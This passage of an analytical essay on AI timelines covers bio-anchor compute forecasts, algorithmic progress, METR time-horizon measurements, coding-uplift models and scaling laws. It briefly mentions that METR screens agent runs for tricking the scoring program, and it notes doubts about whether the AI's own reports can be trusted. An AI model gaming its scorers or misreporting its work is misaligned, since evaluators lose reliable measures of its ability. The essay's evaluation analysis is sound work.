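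Most forecasters would now call that too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimates of the compute required have held up reasonably well, and most of the error came from underestimating growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show growth of 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

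The number of years a gap takes to close is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. GPT-3 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of Cotra's average requirement. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 of an order of magnitude each year, and the gap closes in 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042 counting from 2020. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.029 orders of magnitude each year, and the gap closes in 11.7 years, or about 2032.

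The first of these is a decade earlier than Cotra's median, which suggests that 3.6-fold a year overstates the long-run growth she assumed. Her trends for the years after 2025 combine to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the gap closes in 30 years, in 2050. The 3.6 may be an average that includes the rapid increase she expected before 2025.

Faster growth also changes how much the training method matters. Suppose AGI turns out to need a method that uses 1,000 times more compute. At 3.6-fold a year the extra wait is 5.4 years, and at 10.7-fold it is 2.9 years. The same thing happens across the whole set of anchors, as these dates show (they assume constant growth from 2020 and ignore all of Cotra's limits):

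| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The forecast dates for the short-horizon and long-horizon methods differ by nine years in the slow column and five in the fast one. The fast column also allows a modest test. Effective compute reached the lifetime figure of 10^28 FLOP around 2025 and no transformative model appeared, so that amount isn't enough for the current method. It might still be enough for a method that learns the way people do, in which case the date of AGI depends entirely on when someone invents that method.

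Alexander goes further and argues that the seconds-long horizon is ruled out, since models already manage tasks that take people seconds or even hours and haven't transformed the world. He thinks a horizon of years is unlikely too, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. His argument confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model that has learned mostly from next-token feedback can work for hours, so success on long tasks doesn't show that training needed a long horizon.

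### The mistake about algorithms

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth (on a logarithmic scale). Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra had left out.

The estimate rested mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow benchmark and could not do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. This adjustment made the estimate less accurate, but it explains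 only part of the error, because a halving every 16 months is about 1.7-fold progress a year, still far below 3-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, another reason is that researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, while frontier models had much more room to improve. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

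Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this early on, remarking almost in passing that the algorithm forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers, and this turned out to be the weak point. Nostalgebraist's main complaint, though, was that the report was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue. If it does, even an absurd requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that a forecast can rest on a background assumption and still be useful for calculating when transformative AI will arrive. That seems right, and AI companies now look likely to reach the relevant amounts of compute before the trend breaks.

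Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had argued, in a related criticism, that Cotra should have used ranges instead of fixed numbers for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Ranges would have given some probability to fast growth, which would have raised the chance of AGI by 2030 above 8%.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and in AI research as effective compute grows. Each automated research task speeds up the search for better algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute further. A central quantity is the gap in effective compute between an AI that could do 20% of all tasks and one that could do them all, which Davidson's middle estimate put at four orders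 of magnitude. He estimated another two to get from 1% to 20%. Adding the loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer data, and Astral Codex Ten reports the result as AGI in 2030. Correcting the growth rate was only one of two changes Crox made. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date in the standard run, to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under Davidson's assumptions, this lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and this change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. The average of Crox's scenarios, which allow for compute growth slowing down, was 2030.

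Lowering the requirement about 5,000-fold shortened the forecast by eight years at the old growth rate and six at the new one. The 2.5% figure is a judgement that Crox admitted is hard to ground in data. Anyone who thinks the current method can automate the easy parts of research and then stall would reject both that figure and the assumption that more effective compute leads smoothly from 2.5% to 100%.

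### Evidence that algorithms are doing more of the work

Estimates of algorithmic progress have kept rising. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows about 22-fold. At that rate, it would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in nine years, and a method that needs 1,000 times more compute would take only 2.2 years longer to reach.

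The companies have recently published some of their own data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it would have reached about 2 × 10^26 by 2026, more than twice what these models used. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so anyone who used them to work out algorithmic progress will have credited compute with gains that came from algorithms.

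This may not hold for every model or developer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the 10^26 figure includes the reinforcement learning stages as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied there that the figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Other developers may therefore have needed more compute for similar results.

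Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is a model's average penalty when predicting the next token, so lower is better. Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed the figures with colleagues Denain and Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the gain may be smaller on other material. Progress on benchmarks hasn't sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

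Kaplan's data also show that capability can rise without an improvement in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies used different datasets and test settings. Still, reinforcement learning evidently raised capability without improving next-token prediction, which complicates any forecast that uses a single number for effective compute. The anchors don't specify how to divide that compute among the stages of training, and the stages may have very different returns.

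The feedback loop in Davidson's model also seems to have started. In February, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to matter. In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data, which Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI's help with research explained much of the speedup. METR warned that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

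### When compute growth slows

Physical compute can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long, because much of the growth comes from rising spending. Cotra's limit on a single training run, 1% of GDP, would be around $300 billion in the United States today. Crox thought the current pace could last until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. Investors might pay if AGI looked close, or if AI was already earning enough. Otherwise, growth would slow to the rate at which chips get cheaper.

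Nesov argues that the chances of AGI are therefore concentrated before about 2030. A simple version of the reasoning starts with a forecaster who has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs and gives each order of magnitude above today's level the same chance of being enough. The chance of AGI in any one year is then proportional to the orders of magnitude that companies cover in that year. This table uses Cotra's price trend (1.32-fold a year) for the cases in which spending stops growing:

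| Case | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Extra wait if the method needs 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 2.9 years |
| Spending levels off, algorithms still improve 3-fold a year | 4.0-fold | 0.60 | 5.0 years |
| Spending levels off, algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 0.23 | 13 years |

The yearly chance drops by about two fifths in the middle case and by more than three quarters in the last one. The right-hand column is just as important for judging the effect of the training method. A method that needs a lot of compute would delay AGI by about three years if compute keeps growing as it has, and possibly by more than a decade if companies still don't have enough when growth slows. Misjudging how much compute the method needs would therefore make little difference to a forecast of AGI by 2029,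 but could make a forecast for the 2030s wrong by many years.

Which of the slower cases is more realistic depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much, as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is more doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour, including AI labour, would therefore speed up progress about 3.5-fold if compute stayed the same, and tenfold if compute also grew tenfold. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50% after accounting for the extra research compute the company would have had good reason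 to buy. In that case, algorithms would improve more slowly if spending slowed, but they would still improve.

Compute and algorithms are also linked because some ideas work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. When runs stop growing, no more ideas of this kind become useful. Davidson thinks the effect is small over the few months between a company's measurements of its own progress. It could be larger over a decade of nearly flat compute.

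Kaplan's figures barely change the timing of the slowdown. After seeing them, Nesov cut his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 25,000. If companies are using half as much hardware as outsiders believed, they will reach a spending limit later, but at 3.6-fold growth a year the delay is only about six months.

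## Forecasts built from what AI systems can do

Besides using compute trends, forecasters can measure how fast the abilities of finished models are improving and extend that trend to the level a milestone seems to need. Most of the data is about software engineering, so most of these forecasts are for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

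### How METR measures a time horizon

These forecasts usually start from the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It uses the time a task takes a skilled person as a measure of how hard the task is for a machine.

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.

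METR then fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. In a simple form, the chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k), so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon when the curve is shallow. In May 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These figures imply a k of about 0.84, which means the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time a task doubles in length.

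A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. METR's testers had never seen the projects before, so they worked like new hires or freelancers, and someone who knew the code would have been quicker. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 16 hours of a professional's normal work half the time. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

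The shape of the curve also introduces some error. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest tasks, where an occasional careless failure makes the slope look shallower.

### The latest figures, and why they are harder to get

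In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. METR's original estimate, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

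An increase from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The difference from METR's 3.6 months is probably unimportant, because the two measurements used different tasks, and changing the tasks changes the result. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 that January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

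METR has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. The January set contained 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It used estimates for the others, since timing a task that lasts days means paying several skilled people for days each. No task was longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5 hours to 66 (Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take more than a year to grow from 5 hours to 66.

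The other difficulty is that computers can't easily score much of what models still do badly. On coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The same update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does see improvement on such tasks, but there isn't yet a trend line that a forecaster could extend to a date.

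### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project maintains the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which growing compute, human researchers and AI labour raise effective compute, and AI takes over more of the coding as effective compute rises. To get a date, the project has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It originally set that level with METR's time horizons, and in the August 2026 version it can set the level in three ways.

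To forecast with time horizons, the AI Futures Project chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would have and estimates how much effective compute a model needs to reach it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, cut that horizon from three years to one. The project now lists two serious weaknesses of the method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons will keep growing at a steady rate or accelerate.

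Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the forecast tracks uplift minus one, the part AI adds, and assumes it doubles at regular intervals.

For revenue, they fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index currently rises about 15 points a year. They then guess the company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Because they expect revenue growth to slow, they use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

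The authors give uplift the most weight. They think an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its time horizon or its maker's revenue, and that uplift minus one grows more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is easier still to measure, but it also depends on things like profit margins and how much of its compute a company sells to customers.

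All three methods gave similar dates. Daniel Kokotajlo sees this as reason for somewhat more confidence, since the authors guessed the inputs before seeing the results, although Eli Lifland had already looked at results from the simple uplift model. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose all the inputs, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed. All three methods also rely on the same simulated growth in effective compute, so an error there would move every date in the same direction.

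### Working through the uplift calculation

A simplified published version has only three inputs. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings and therefore about 21 months.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

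| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04x today | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target matters least, because even a target of 100x would add only a year. The definition of an Automated Coder doesn't contain a number, and the full model's median is 32x. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because the model ignores the possibility that AIs will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The doubling time matters more, because any error in it applies to every doubling.

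Today's uplift can affect the forecast date most, but only if it is close to 1x. The difference between 3x and 4x changes the date by about three months, while the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x changes it by almost a year, because the excess over 1x has to double more than twice to grow from 0.04 to 0.2.

In the full model, the doubling time can also shrink as an Automated Coder gets closer. The simple version leaves this out, which is probably part of why Kokotajlo's August median, November 2027, is six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

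### Evidence for each input

Estimates of today's uplift range from almost none to fourfold. METR's experiments with developers gave 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the geometric mean of their answers was 4x. The staff probably overestimated, since it is hard to know how long a job would have taken without help.

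Between the two, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research labour, and coding alone would presumably be higher. METR (2026) reached a higher figure in July by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. It used a standard economic formula in which research output is code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of time researchers spend coding. If code output rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, researcher uplift is 8^β, which is about 2.8x if researchers spend half their time coding, 1.9x if they spend 30% and 4.3x if they spend 70%. The method assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

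OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question is close to the definition of Automated Coder, a milestone at which the answer for software engineers would be 100%. If the remaining 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, the uplift is 1/0.6, or 1.7x. This crude conversion matches Greenblatt's figure and is a little below Kokotajlo's 2x.

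The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys. In September 2025, the median uplift reported by 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool was 1.25x. Seven months later the figure was 4x. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

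If employees always reported three times the real gain, the doubling time would be unaffected. But the estimate would be wrong if the exaggeration has been growing, and enthusiasm for a popular new model could have inflated the later survey. The two surveys also used different averages and different groups of people. Someone who distrusts the surveys enough to start from 1.2x should probably distrust the doubling time as well, and METR's experiments don't provide another estimate of it.

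### The November forecast

The August medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming progress as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier notes implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed none, so the earlier dates may not be strictly comparable.

The August forecast lasted less than three months. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This milestone is more advanced than the Automated Coder, and is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

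METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7x acceleration from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.7). They point out that this is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs compute. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so 1.7x progress with the same compute takes about 2.6 times as much labour. That is close to the 2.8x METR calculated in July from code output, but both figures come from Anthropic's data, so they could share the same errors.

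Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. This is a bad miss for the model, and the authors say they haven't reached firm conclusions about the cause. They checked the new forecast with several simple methods that don't depend on the whole model:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
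| August model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The forecast dates span about 18 months. The earliest comes from the model that had just been badly wrong, and it moves later if the simulations must also match the estimated 1.2x acceleration for May. The latest comes from the simplest method, which assumes a steady exponential trend and doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development.

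All of this rests largely on one report, and the public can't check its main evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help competitors speed up their research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which also quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR estimated a total speedup of 1.3x to 3x. At the bottom of that range, attributing 80% of the speedup to AI would give about 1.2x, which is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is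 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Is any time horizon long enough?

Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months each, so models would reach it in autumn 2028. If the requirement is three working years, the date is only about six months later. Even a large error in the required horizon therefore has a modest effect on the date, so long as some horizon is enough and growth stays exponential.

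Perhaps no horizon is long enough. Every task in METR's set comes with clear instructions and a known way to judge success, but engineers at an AI company also have to decide what to build, coordinate with each other and notice when the goal was wrong. A model might keep getting better at longer and longer well-specified tasks without ever learning to do these things. This is a large part of why the authors now prefer uplift. If an AI is bad at these parts of the job, engineers save less time and the measured uplift is lower.

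The trend might also bend upward, because each doubling probably requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, while going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task means learning to plan, test and recover from mistakes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach a horizon of one working year in 17 months instead of 22. They also pass every finite horizon within 36 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total. If each doubling takes 10% more time, reaching one working year takes 29 months, and the horizon never becomes unlimited.

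METR tested for such a bend in its data from 2019 to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Since then, the doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four. That could be an early sign of an upward bend or a single step up to a faster steady rate, and the horizon data can't yet show which.

### What coding measures miss

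METR lists several reasons why a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They did much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

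Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low standard. He says an engineer whose work failed half the time wouldn't keep the job, and that METR has no figures for 95% or 99% success.

These objections mostly concern the level of the horizon, and an error in the level delays the forecast by a fixed amount. If the real horizon is a quarter of the measured one, the forecast date is later by two doublings, or about seven months. Using Mythos Preview's 80% horizon instead of its 50% horizon would delay it by 2.4 doublings, or about eight and a half months. An error in the growth rate would matter much more, because the gap between benchmarks and real work would keep widening.

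Ramez Naam makes that stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. Naam finds that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than on benchmarks and that the gap grows every month. OpenAI's figures clearly show the shorter horizons. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's figure for public models in November was 27 hours, roughly 12 times the October horizon.

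The same fit gives a doubling time of about five months, longer than METR's 3.6 months. At 80% success, it gives a horizon of about 15 minutes in both months, which agrees with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. But 15 minutes is far shorter than the shortest tasks in these figures, so only the direction of this result is useful.

At METR's growth rate, models would take 35 months to get from October's two hours to one working year, reaching it in September 2029. At one doubling every five months, they would take 49 months, reaching it in November 2030. The lower starting point therefore delays the 2028 date by about a year, and slower growth delays it by more than another year.

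Redwood Research is less worried about a widening gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's older tasks, and that this ratio isn't growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, it puts horizons at around 20 times METR's figure, though it had previously expected about four times. By these estimates, a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on typical company tasks.

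OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The average can rise quickly while the lowest rate stays low, and the company can't dismiss its engineers until the AI is good enough at its weakest task. Halstead also raises the possibility that uplift will grow more slowly once it is limited by whether engineers can trust what the AI did and reported.

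### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also forecasts by comparing events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The group calculates how fast each quantity the scenario predicted has moved relative to the predicted pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at about 65% of that pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions count and how to average them. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

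This is a good result for a detailed scenario written 16 months earlier. Its misses included public concern about AI, which barely changed in the survey the authors had chosen, and a prediction that China would have combined its leading AI projects by mid-2026. The authors also found that AI had been helping software research less at the scenario's start than they had thought, which lowers the measured pace for that item.

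The grades are weaker evidence about the date of an Automated Coder than the 70% to 90% range might suggest. The group graded its own predictions, dropped some outdated ones, and chose the method of averaging. More importantly, it could grade only the least controversial part of the scenario, in which AI gets steadily better at coding and companies spend more on compute. People who expect AGI in 2045 could agree with most of that but would disagree with the next part, in which AI research runs mainly on AI labour and progress becomes several times faster.

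METR's November assessment bears on that part. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, which had looked 10% to 30% too fast in August. The November result covers one central measure and is an estimate for a single company, while the August grade averages many published figures.

### The training method behind the trend

Time horizons, uplift and revenue all measure results, so a forecaster can extrapolate them without knowing how companies trained the models. This is useful because companies publish little about training, but it also means the forecasts don't directly show which method will produce an Automated Coder or AGI.

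METR's trend line already covers several training methods, because companies added most of the stages after pretraining during the years it spans. Marcus makes this point about the Mythos result and suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) similarly argues that some of the recent speedup happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than because companies put more effort into research.

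*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning and predicts that it won't last. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of compute, so companies could increase it far faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total, so the post expected horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is the same rate, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then.

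METR's tasks also favour this training method, because every task in the main set has an automatic scorer. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore be specific to work that can be scored automatically. Lifland suspects that running short of training data would make the dates a bit later, particularly where model-generated data is a poor substitute, but the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Its authors also write that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

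Two people can therefore accept the same measurements and still forecast different dates. Someone who thinks the current method will keep doubling the horizon every 3.6 months would forecast a one-year horizon in autumn 2028. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, and expects the earlier seven-month doubling time to return immediately, would forecast it for mid-2030.

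## Experiments on how far the current training method scales

How long the recent pace can last depends partly on how much models improve when each stage of training gets more compute. Researchers have measured this for pretraining since 2020 and have published comparable measurements for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks since late 2025.

### What more pretraining buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss (its average penalty when predicting the next token) from the compute that went into it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, uses this form:

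L = A × C^(−α) + E

C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). If α is 0.15, for example, that factor is 0.71, so 100 units of reducible loss fall to 71 after the first tenfold increase, 50 after the second and 35 after the third. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. But the gains shrink gradually, and a developer can estimate them from small models before paying for a large run.

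The advice on how to spend the compute has changed more than the formula. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing the model faster than its training data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same pace (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). Companies now depart from the 2022 advice too. Microsoft says its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 training tokens for each weight the model uses at a time, several times the most compute-efficient amount, because this produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

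Better methods lower the whole curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on architecture, optimisation and data let the company match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Under the formula, that gain is equivalent to a training run ten times larger. Some of it may have come from catching up with rivals, though Meta says its method is also more efficient than those behind the leading base models it could compare.

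The formula predicts loss, but people care about ability, and the doubts of 2025 came from that difference. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and new abilities appeared as it did so. GPT-4.5 used another ten times more compute but disappointed many people, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. With an α of 0.15, a hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase removes 29% of it, so the formula predicted a much smaller improvement for GPT-4.5 than for earlier generations. Another possibility is that loss kept falling as predicted but the extra text taught the model little that users wanted. Loss figures alone are not enough to distinguish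 these explanations.

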